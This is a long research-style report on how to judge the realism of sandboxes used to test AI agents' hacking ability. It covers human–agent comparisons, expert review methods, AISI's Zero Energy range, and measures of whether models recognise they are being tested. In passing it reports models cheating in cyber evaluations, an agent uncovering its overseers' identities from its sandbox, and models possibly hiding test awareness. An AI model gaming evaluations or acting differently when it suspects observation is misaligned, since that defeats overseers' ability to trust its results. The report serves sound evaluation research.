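The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. The advantage shrank to 2.84 times among the top quarter of each group, 2.3 times among the top tenth and 1.69 times among the top 5%. The top 5% of 120 teams is six teams, so the last figure depends on very few AI-assisted entrants.

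The 3.2 is also an average of ratios. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate, then averaged the results, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as an easy one. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 4, so the average is 3, but AI-assisted teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, Hack The Box gives solve rates of 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

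Every AI-assisted team failed on the same three challenges, while the best human team solved all 36. This is the "only agents stall" pattern at the level of whole challenges. Hack The Box attributes the AI teams' smaller advantage on hard challenges to the need for creative reasoning, but a missing tool, a refusal or a lack of time could produce the same solve rates. Transcripts of the AI teams' attempts at the three challenges would show which of these was the cause.

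People also steered the AI-assisted teams, so their results don't show where an agent gets stuck alone. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that finished fifth without anyone solving a challenge by hand. But 0ca, the entrant, watched for when Claude Code or Codex stopped and encouraged it to try something new. Such encouragement removes the most common cause of failure in the o1 runs that Kwa and colleagues classified, which was giving up too early.

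The accounts of the contest disagree about whether AI-assisted teams were faster overall. Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved a challenge, the AI-assisted ones were 43% faster, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both report that the best AI-assisted teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

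Skill is another confounder, since teams chose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a later Hack The Box contest had agents, but these may have been strong teams that would have ranked high without them. If the same was true of NeuroGrid, part of the AI advantage there came from the skill of the people on the teams.

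### Puzzles that stop people and not agents

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI assistance helped novices most on the first questions of each attack sequence. They suggest it gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Many novices therefore had trouble getting started, and a group that stops at the first question provides almost no information about how realistic the later questions are.

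Nearly all the human participants failed to solve the harder sequences. When RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each one in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20, and the person in charge stepped in only when a process hung.

The participants were deliberately not experts, so this contrast doesn't show that the challenges are unrealistic. Testing experts on the same sequences would show whether the difficulty lies in the puzzles or in the participants' lack of training. RAND concludes that puzzles and passive networks are becoming too easy to distinguish between strong agents, and that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Contests can also become too easy to show where agents fail. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges in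 an earlier Hack The Box event in April 2025, which left each of those teams with one unsolved challenge to learn from.

### How well human time predicts an agent's difficulty

Timing people takes much less work than coding failure points, and it would be enough if the steps that take people longest were also the ones that stop agents. This is roughly true across Kwa and colleagues' tasks. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the average success rate of all their models (R² is about 0.80 in the text and 0.83 in the accompanying chart).

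Much of this fit comes from the range of the tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. Almost any model does better at naming a file type than at a day of programming. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, with the same scatter throughout, an R² of 0.83 for the whole range would correspond to only about 0.14 for tasks between one and eight hours. Human times give an evaluator little help in predicting which of two afternoon-long steps will stop an agent.

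The time a human needs for a task can be a poor guide to how long an agent will take. Digital Today reports that, for one reverse-engineering task in AISI's tests, AISI said a human expert might need about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes 22 seconds, about 70 times faster. Even if the human estimate is four times too high, GPT-5.5 was still about 17 times faster.

Success rates, which measure reliability rather than speed, show the same problem. GPT-5.5 completed all but one of AISI's longest short-suite tasks on every attempt. If its true success rate on a 12-hour task is 95%, METR's formula with b = 1 predicts 92% on a 20-hour task. But GPT-5.5 reached the end of The Last Ones, a range AISI rates at 20 hours, in only 2 of 10 attempts, even with a far larger token limit. The range's steps build on each other, so failing at any one of them is enough to stop a run.

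Different models also tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 according to Kwa and colleagues. If three models stall at the same step, they may share a weakness, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than three independent observations would be.

### The same steps by different methods

People and agents can follow the same plan and still fail for different reasons, because they carry it out differently. Wang and colleagues hired three qualified freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and ran four agent set-ups on the same tasks. They recorded the freelancers' mouse movements, typing and screens. Software cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related pieces and named their goals. The researchers then corrected the matches between human and agent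 steps by hand.

At this level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. They had much less in common one level down, where agents matched 34.9% of the finer steps of people who wrote code and only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. The agents used code for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while most people worked in graphical programs such as Excel and PowerPoint.

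This difference led agents and people to fail at different points. Agents struggled to read scanned documents and to convert their work into the file formats that people use. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower than the freelancers', but they took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed. Agents also tended to reach the end of a task whether or not they had done it correctly. One agent had trouble with the company reports it had been given and searched the web for others.

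The tasks were ordinary office work and the agents dated from 2025, so the specific weaknesses may not carry over to network attacks or current models. But ARTEMIS also relied on code in the university network, which hurt it on TinyPilot and helped it with the old Dell server. This reliance also means that how closely two failure profiles match depends on the level of detail, so an evaluator who uses four broad milestones will find a closer match than one who uses forty narrow ones.

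### When a match supports realism

If people and agents get stuck at the same step of a sandbox, the step is probably hard or broken, but that doesn't make it realistic. For example, both might lose hours to a missing password that any real company would have stored somewhere. Whether the step is realistic depends on what happens at the corresponding step of the real job. Recordings of real penetration tests would show whether practitioners get stuck there too, and on the same thing.

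A person and an agent sometimes get stuck at the same step by chance. In a range with four steps where stalls are evenly spread, this will happen in a quarter of cases. The person might fail to break into the database because they don't know that type of database, and the agent because it has used up its tokens. Categorizing the cause of each stall reveals these coincidences, as does changing the step. If more documentation gets the person through and a higher token limit gets the agent through, they faced different obstacles. METR ran a test of this kind by scrambling file names, which slowed people down but raised o1's success rate.

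A match between where people and agents get stuck deserves more weight if adding an obstacle to the range slows both groups, removing it helps both, and practitioners report the same obstacle at work. Even then, the match supports the realism of only the steps that the evaluator compared.

A mismatch between where people and agents get stuck isn't evidence that a sandbox is unrealistic. The university network was real, and people and agents still got stuck in different places on it. In a faithful copy of that network, most professionals should exploit the flaw in TinyPilot, and the 2025 version of ARTEMIS should miss it. If both exploited it equally easily, the evaluator should suspect that the copy had made the flaw more obvious than it was on the real network.

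## Structured realism reviews by experts

In a realism review, experts judge how closely an environment matches the real setting it represents. They all answer the same questions, and the evaluator collects their answers before anyone discusses them. Experts can review an environment before people and agents have attempted it, while it is still easy to change, but an evaluator can compare where people and agents get stuck only afterwards. Experts may also notice things that are missing from the environment.

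### Choosing reviewers and giving them access

The people who built the environment should not review it. They know what each machine is for, so they easily overlook a missing clue or a setting that differs from the plan. They also have an interest in a favourable verdict.

Builders can still supply reasons that a reviewer can check. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an AI system for defending networks, gives several for its two test ranges. The industrial section follows two published standards, and the office section contains a weakness in the certificates that prove a user's identity. SpecterOps, a US security company, found the same weakness in most of the real certificate systems it documented. But evidence that each feature is common doesn't show that the combination is common. If three features each occur independently in 60% of company networks, only about 22% of networks have all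 three.

Independent reviewers are hard to find in a small field. SpecterOps helped AISI build the Zero Energy range, and in a testimonial on SpecterOps' product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the company with designing and building earlier ranges too. If SpecterOps staff also reviewed the ranges, the reviewers and builders would have the same idea of a typical network because they had learned it from the same clients. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, and those people would also make the best reviewers.

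A panel should include people from different jobs. A penetration tester knows how an attack unfolds, a system administrator knows what companies run, and a security team member knows which alerts somebody would investigate. Reviewers should be able to answer "I can't judge this", because guesses outside their specialism add noise.

The evaluator then tells the panel which real setting the range represents and what claim the results will support. The description of the setting needs to be specific, such as "a research company with 200 employees and no night-time security staff" rather than "a company network", so that reviewers have something to compare the range with. They also need the network diagram, the list of software versions and settings, and the agent's instructions.

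Documents describe the range as designed, so each reviewer should also spend a few hours in the range as built, starting with the same account and tools as the agent. It helps to withhold the planned solution at first, because a reviewer who already knows which file contains a password can't judge how hard the password is to find. After exploring, the reviewer can read the solution and judge whether a real company would have left the password there.

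### Rating features separately and measuring agreement

An overall score for realism is hard to interpret, because one reviewer may be thinking of the software and another of the lack of a security team. The evaluator should ask about each feature separately and collect the ratings before any discussion, since a confident colleague can sway the others.

The content validity index is the share of experts who rate an item acceptable. Researchers in nursing and psychology use it to decide which questions belong in a questionnaire. Experts usually rate each item from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counts as acceptable. Here are invented ratings of a range by six reviewers:

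| Feature | Ratings | Acceptable | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the network | 4, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Accounts and logins | 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Clues and false leads | 3, 3, 2, 4, 2, 3 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Response of defenders | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

A common rule for panels of six or more requires a score of at least 0.78, so the layout and the logins pass. The clues fail because two reviewers objected. The evaluator should find out why, since those two may be the only reviewers who have worked in that kind of company.

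With six people, chance matters a good deal. If only 60% of all qualified experts would accept a feature, a random panel of six would still give it an index of 0.83 or higher about 23% of the time. Some researchers therefore correct the index for chance. The probability that exactly A of N reviewers accept an item by tossing coins is

p = N! / (A! × (N - A)!) × 0.5^N

and the corrected index is (index - p) / (1 - p). For the logins, p is 6/64, or about 0.09, and the corrected value is 0.82. For the clues, p is 15/64 and the value falls from 0.67 to 0.56. The correction deals with guessing, but it doesn't help if all six reviewers share the same mistaken belief about real networks.

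Readers need the index for each feature, because an average can hide a serious omission. Suppose every reviewer accepts nine of a range's ten features as realistic, but none accepts the tenth, the defenders' response. The average is 0.90, which many researchers would consider excellent, yet the range can't show whether an agent would be caught.

### Recording departures and their direction

For each departure from reality, reviewers should write down what differs, how they know, and whether it makes the agent look more or less capable than it is. Readers can't tell from a low rating whether the flaw makes the test too easy or too hard.

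AISI did this in broad terms when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It acknowledged that its ranges were "easier targets" because they lacked defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for noisy actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones.

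Whether an unrealistic feature makes a test easier or harder often depends on the claim being tested. A cyber range with no employees is harder for an attacker who would normally trick someone into revealing a password, but easier for one who makes machines behave oddly, since nobody is there to report it. When reviewers don't know which way the effect goes, they should record that too, because readers tend to assume a simulation is easier than the real thing.

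### Repeated anonymous estimates

Experts may need to estimate a number, such as how many hours a comparable real attack would take or what share of companies have a given weakness. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects such estimates in rounds. Each expert anonymously gives an estimate and a reason. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts then revise their figures or defend them. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds more easily, and a senior expert is less able to dominate.

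Researchers used the method with nine experts in a 2025 model of cyber risk from AI. A panel that size can produce a useful median, but it has only one or two people with any given specialism.

Suppose nine experts estimate how long practitioners would need for the real counterpart of a simulated attack. These are invented figures, in hours:

Round 1: 15, 20, 30, 40, 40, 60, 80, 120, 300

Round 2: 25, 30, 40, 40, 50, 60, 60, 80, 120

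The median rises from 40 to 50 hours and the mean falls from 78 to 56. Perhaps the expert who said 300 assumed a watchful security team and the one who said 15 assumed none. In that case, the question was ambiguous, and the coordinator should specify the level of security before asking again.

The highest estimate was 20 times the lowest in the first round and about 5 times in the second. The narrower range doesn't show that the second round is more accurate, since people also move towards the middle to avoid standing out. The evaluator should publish the estimates from both rounds with the reasons for them. A few timed attempts would be better evidence than further rounds.

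### Believability, plausibility and faithful construction

Rubrics differ in what reviewers must judge. At CIDeX 2025, a Singaporean exercise in defending critical infrastructure, researchers used a questionnaire about believability, which is a form of apparent realism. Participants can report whether something felt wrong, but their answers depend on what they saw. Someone who spent the day reading alerts can say whether the alerts looked normal, but may not know whether the servers behind them had realistic settings.

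Specific questions, such as "Which alerts would you not expect to see at work?", help the designer find things to fix. "Was the exercise realistic?" is less useful because people who enjoyed the exercise may say yes out of politeness.

A scale from September 2026 has separate ratings for how plausible a condition is and how faithfully the environment builds it. This is useful because an implausible condition and a badly built one need different repairs. Zero Energy, for example, runs entirely on the simulated company's own premises. Few real companies do, so the condition has limited plausibility even if every server is a perfect copy of a real one. The repair would be to add cloud services. Nearly every industrial site has controllers, so including one is highly plausible, but a designer might build it badly, as a crude program that accepts any command. The repair would then be a better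 imitation.

The two scores should stay separate. On a 1-to-5 scale, a common condition that the designer built badly (5 and 1) averages the same as a fairly common one built fairly well (3 and 3). The first environment may be much more misleading, because an agent could exploit a crudely simulated controller in a way that would never work on a real one.

### When a language model gives the scores

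A language model assigned the scores on the September 2026 scale. This method is cheap enough to rate thousands of conditions. However, the model's scores can replace expert ratings only if experts who rate the same conditions without seeing its answers mostly agree with it.

Simple agreement is a weak test because most conditions in a carefully built range are acceptable. Suppose experts and a model each rate 100 conditions and each accept 90:

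| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 82 | 8 |
| Model rejects | 8 | 2 |

The model and the experts agree on 84 of the 100 conditions, but two raters who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.84 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The purpose of a review is to find the conditions that experts would reject, and the model rejected only 2 of those 10.

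A fair comparison needs several experts, since the model can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other. It should also cover environments from more than one designer, because a model might learn to recognise and reward one team's tidy documentation. AISI has published a statistical framework, *LLM judges on trial*, for assessing how reliable such automatic graders are while answering the main research question.

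What the model sees matters as much as how well it judges. If it reads only a description of a range, it can rate only the plan. AISI itself has divided the work between people and programs. Ghanem said in 2025 that automatic graders were useful for summarising where agents got stuck in hundreds or thousands of runs, but that human grading was still the fastest way to judge malware written by models, partly because models could use so many different techniques. Graders have improved since then, but any particular one still needs the comparison with experts. (Asking the tested model whether its own surroundings look real is a different measurement with its own difficulties.)

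### What capture-the-flag tasks leave out

Ghanem's February 2025 talk shows how one expert's criticisms can become a list of features to review. AISI had been adapting public capture-the-flag tasks and commissioning its own. The public tasks came with records of human attempts, but their solutions were often online, and a pass-or-fail result revealed little about partial progress. Ghanem also thought the tasks left out most of what makes attacking a company difficult.

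| Criticism | Likely effect on the result | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network, where every machine can reach every other | Overstates ability | Three separately managed sections, though a router error weakened the separation |
| One operating system, usually Linux | Could go either way | Windows targets, attacked from a Linux machine |
| No substantial false leads | Overstates ability | No planted route, so the agent has to sort useful leads from useless ones |
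| No realistic monitoring | Overstates ability | Automated protection on each machine, but nobody responds |
| Dull work left out | Unclear | A small network without old clutter, so probably less dull work than in a real company |

In a typical task, Ghanem said, the agent faces at most a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated environments that share one operating system). It can see the whole layout with a quick scan, so it hardly needs to explore. The final check is also narrow, because finding a string doesn't show that the agent could get stolen data out of the network or cause physical effects. Of the skills these tasks leave out, he would want to test first whether an agent can avoid detection by a monitoring system.

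He thought a designer could fix these faults by adding a monitor, some decoy machines or a second operating system to an existing puzzle. AISI chose to build from scratch because it would have been hard to run operating systems other than Linux or monitor the network realistically in its container-based set-up, even with extra networking tools. It also avoided programs that generate ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses. These programs can combine weaknesses in many ways, but they don't easily spread a coherent set of clues across the network.

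The criticisms come from one practitioner, who was building the alternative. He gave no measurements of how much each omission changes an agent's score. An evaluator could measure this by adding the missing features to the same task one at a time and rerunning the agent. He is clearly right that the omissions limit what evaluators can conclude from a high score. Capture-the-flag tasks remain useful for testing a single skill with little effort, and an agent that fails at all of them is unlikely to do well in a full range.

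Improving one kind of realism can reduce another. AISI ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines on its own servers to support Windows and realistic monitoring. In Zero Energy, this setup forced AISI to turn off Windows' Credential Guard protection.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its network has three Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines, and a forest is a separately administered part of it.

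The agent starts on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with many hacking tools, and has no login for the company's systems. It has to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the research domain's built-in administrator. An attacker can often log in with this kind of hash without unscrambling it. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
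|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No solution |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No solution |

Mathur reports that an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this range, because a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below 78%. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they provide very little evidence of how the success rate would vary between companies.

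AISI published many of the departures from real networks, so they can be sorted by probable direction. The directions in this table are inferred from AISI's descriptions.

| Departure | Probable effect on the agent's success |
|---|---|
| No security team or incident response | Easier than a well-defended company |
| Credential Guard turned off | Easier |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network, but similar to many real ones |
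| Router error | Easier start |
| Narrow goal, a single password hash | Easier than stealing data or causing damage |
| Internet turned off | Harder, because the agent can't look anything up |
| Small network with no real users and no old equipment | Could go either way |
| No cloud services | Could go either way |

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This doesn't make the range less realistic, but it means the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

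The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models' capabilities. That is reasonable, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper could all improve the result. But the success rate does not establish a floor for attacks on real companies, because several of the range's departures from real networks made it easier. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. His judgement relies on the agency's knowledge of real networks as well as on the test.

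The experts' forecast of the range's difficulty was wrong. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two such models solved it the first time AISI used the range. But the router error made the range easier than the one AISI had in mind, so this wasn't a clean test of the forecast. The result also doesn't show that the experts were wrong about the range's realism, which is separate from its difficulty.

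### What the reviewers missed

The router error let the models get past the network's outer barrier with faked connections and reach even the domain controllers (the servers that check logins), though the models still had no passwords. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", a normal arrangement in penetration testing where the client gives the tester a position inside the network. So the results are still useful, but as evidence about an attacker who is already partly inside.

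Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own checks didn't catch the error and that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. The NCSC claim is second-hand, taken from another outlet's summary. It would be unsurprising, because the NCSC reviewed the architecture, and a sound architecture can contain a badly configured router that doesn't show up on a network diagram.

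A practitioner who began on the Kali machine might have discovered within hours that the barrier didn't work, but a single practitioner might also have missed it. If one tester in five would notice such an error, five testers working separately would all miss it about a third of the time. To help catch these errors, the evaluator can list which machines should be able to reach which others and have a program try every connection, including faked ones, before the first run.

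A practitioner's run would also have shown whether anyone could solve the range, which could not be established from documents. In a range with a planted route, the evaluator can run the designer's solution to check that every step works. Zero Energy has no planted route, so before the Astra models succeeded, a failure could have meant that the range was very secure, that something in it was broken, or that the agent was weak. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became much easier to interpret once another model had solved the range.

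Help Net Security's account, which draws on AISI's technical report, mentions no human attempt at Zero Energy. Without one, GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours can't be compared with a human time, and r(human) can't be calculated even roughly. For The Last Ones, there is at least AISI's estimate of 20 hours for a human. A team of professionals might solve Zero Energy in two days or fail to solve it in two months, and these outcomes would lead to very different conclusions about what the models add to existing attackers' abilities.

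Practitioners would also find smaller faults, such as a service that crashes under a normal scan or a login page that takes a minute to load. Reviewers rarely find these in a short visit. Agents find some, but they may exploit a fault without reporting it. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts of successful runs as suspiciously as those of failed ones. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

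AISI plans to strengthen the separation between parts of the network in the next version of Zero Energy and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The difference between the two success rates would show how much difficulty the outer barrier adds. Practitioners could also attempt the range from both positions. If reviewers wrote down beforehand where they expected people to get stuck, the attempts would also show how far to trust the reviewers' judgement of the next range.

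## Measuring how realistic an environment looks to an AI agent

A sandbox that satisfies every expert reviewer may still look like a test to the agent inside it, because agents and people notice different things. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an April 2026 experiment in which the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox with almost no network access. The institute told the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

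OpenClaw identified AISI by name and worked out the full name of the employee running it. AISI's name appeared in network settings and in the certificates that servers use to prove their identity, and the employee's username appeared in the settings for looking up web addresses. A single request also returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for its research, and OpenClaw used them to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's work. AISI tried to close the leaks after each round, but OpenClaw repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

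AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can find out, not what it would notice while working on another task. But these traces would matter little to a human reviewer, who already knows who built the sandbox and has no reason to read its certificates.

### Why people and agents notice different things

An agent receives a sandbox as text. When it lists a folder, it gets every file name, size and timestamp at once, and it can read dozens of files in the time a person needs to read one. A person skims and probably won't notice if all the files have the same creation date.

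Agents have also learned from huge amounts of public text, including benchmarks and papers about testing AI. An agent may recognise the format of a capture-the-flag task, or even the particular puzzle, while a system administrator who has never played one would not.

People rely on cues outside the screen to judge whether work is real. A penetration tester knows a job is real because there is a contract, a client who phones and a colleague at the next desk. An agent usually has none of these in real work either, so it can't infer much from their absence. It has to judge by the text, so small flaws in the text affect its judgment more than a person's.

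The table lists some cues that could reveal to an AI agent that it is being tested. The first two are invented examples, and the others come from studies of simulated tests.

| Cue | Why it suggests a test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A firm called Example Corp, with employees called John Smith and Jane Doe | They are standard placeholder names | Use specific and varied names |
| Empty mailboxes, and hundreds of files created in the same minute | Real systems build up a history over years | Add old files, messages and logins |
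| A project that is too clean | Real projects contain clutter | Start from a real project |
| A tempting opportunity that appears early and in plain view | Somebody seems to have planted it | Place it later, among ordinary material |
| Text implying that nobody is watching | Real instructions rarely mention this | Remove it |
| Results of commands that contradict each other | Something is inventing the results | Run real software |

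Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes several of these repairs. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, tests another by inventing a scenario, playing the user and simulating the results of the tested model's commands. Anthropic's revisions included giving scenarios specific and varied names and locations, removing language that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler.

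Removing every identifying detail may not help. AISI warns that an empty environment can itself signal a test. A builder who deletes the real username from the settings should replace it with a believable one.

Unlike Petri, cyber ranges run real software, so commands give consistent results and the last cue in the table should be rare. The remaining cues are mostly about content, such as names, history and the absence of users.

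### Asking the model, and how to read an AUC

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model many transcripts of conversations or agent runs, some from tests and some from real use, and ask whether each comes from a test. Evaluators often summarise the answers as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more likely to come from a test than a random transcript from real use.

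Suppose a model rates six transcripts from 0 to 100, where 100 means "certainly a test". These are invented scores:

Tests: 90, 60, 45

Real cases: 70, 30, 20

Three tests and three real cases make nine pairs. The test with a score of 90 scores higher than all three real cases, and the tests with scores of 60 and 45 each score higher than two, so the model ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly. The AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

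A question that mentions tests may make the model more suspicious of every transcript. This can change the number of correct answers without changing the AUC. If the question added 10 points to every score in the example, the model would rate four transcripts above 50 instead of three, but the ranking, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. The AUC can change if the question raises some scores more than others.

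A high AUC also doesn't mean that most of the transcripts a model flags as tests are tests. A model with an AUC of about 0.88 might flag 80% of tests and 20% of real cases. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts are tests, it would flag 8 tests and 198 real cases, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models and people can tell tests from real use. Nine leading models of the time classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, while a human group, which Needham and colleagues call a simple baseline, had 0.92. This means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the people would have rated the real one as more likely to be a test about 8% of the time, and the best model about 17%. Both did better on transcripts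 of agents at work, where the highest AUC for a model was 0.95.

The people in this comparison judged transcripts and did not work in the environments. The transcripts also came from many kinds of conversation and task, so the 0.92 doesn't show how well a penetration tester would recognise a simulated company network.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, most of them newer than those Needham and colleagues tested, on 746 transcripts. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models, which suggests that models are getting better at this task.

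The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores can't be compared directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in the earlier study but 0.76 in the newer one. There seems to be no human score for the newer set, so the 0.89 doesn't show whether models still trail people.

### How the question changes the answer

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and asked all the other models the same questions. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set like this can lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08. They assembled 20 questions, including four from Needham and colleagues. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best combination.

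A model can give opposite answers about whether the same transcript is a test, depending on what it is asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read transcripts from a coding benchmark and from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. It labelled at most 5% of them as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but over 89% when they asked about the origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain a task that would be useful to somebody. On the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks, the share of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 labelled as tests ranged from 60% on a question about origin to at least 95% on one about authenticity.

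The writing style of the model in a transcript also affects how realistic the transcript looks to a judge. Li and colleagues took transcripts of real coding sessions by six models and had each model judge all of them. Every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, but it should have explained none because all the transcripts came from the same kind of source. If the real transcripts come from one model and the test transcripts from another, the AUC partly measures the difference between the two models' styles.

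Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, and neither study tests whether a model might hide its awareness by giving wrong answers.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can avoid asking it whether an environment looks real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, on 200 prompts from real conversations and 200 from evaluations. A simple linear classifier could separate the two groups in models of various sizes and designs. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups, but not that the model uses it. The classifier might also have picked up a difference in style between chat messages and test questions.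 Outside evaluators usually can't inspect the leading commercial models in this way.

### Counting unprompted remarks

Another measure is how often an agent remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, counted such remarks in simulated work at an AI company, where the model had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

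| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 made no such remarks, but this is weak evidence that it suspected nothing, because Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning and it writes little while using tools. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which models that don't write out their reasoning voiced suspicion less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware.

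Counting remarks about being tested can also overstate a model's awareness. Souly and colleagues counted any mention of a possible test, but the models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real. An evaluator who wants to measure whether a model believes it is being tested has to read what follows the remark.

The count also depends on how the evaluator treats abandoned attempts. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious and try something else. Suppose the model mentions a test in the first version of a conversation but not in the second. The rate is zero if the evaluator counts only the last version, 100% if a remark in any version counts, and 50% if the evaluator averages the two. Souly and colleagues separately report rates calculated in each of these three ways.

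Models occasionally say they suspect a test even when the request is real. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave two Claude models the opening messages of real conversations involving harmful requests, and the models voiced suspicion about 1% of the time. The useful figure is therefore the difference between the rate in tests and the rate in comparable real work.

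### Picking the real transcript from a pair

The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a model, shown one transcript from a test and one from real use, ranks the test transcript as more realistic. If one test transcript ranks higher in 8 of 25 pairs, its win rate is 32%. Because the model compares two transcripts, the measure doesn't depend on how suspicious the model is in general.

A model that can't tell the two transcripts apart would have a win rate of about 50%. If a model gave each transcript a fixed score and compared the scores, the win rate would be 1 minus the AUC, so a win rate of 10% would correspond to an AUC of 0.90. In practice, the model sees the transcripts side by side, which may help it notice differences.

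A win rate above 50% means that the model tends to misclassify tests as real use, perhaps because its picture of real use is inaccurate. A rate this high is not a sign of perfect realism.

Kissane and colleagues preferred the win rate to asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a realism score from 0 to 10. The scores clustered at a few values, and the model sometimes rated real transcripts from Claude Code as almost certainly tests. The win rate varied more smoothly, which made it easier to see whether a change to the test had helped.

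Kissane and colleagues used this method to evaluate a simple improvement. Petri's auditor normally invents the tested model's instructions, tools and program code, but they let it draw on a library of real ones. In five coding scenarios with ten runs each, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. When Sonnet 4.5 explained how it had recognised a test, it mentioned a "too clean" transcript far less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had trouble keeping track of a more complicated environment.

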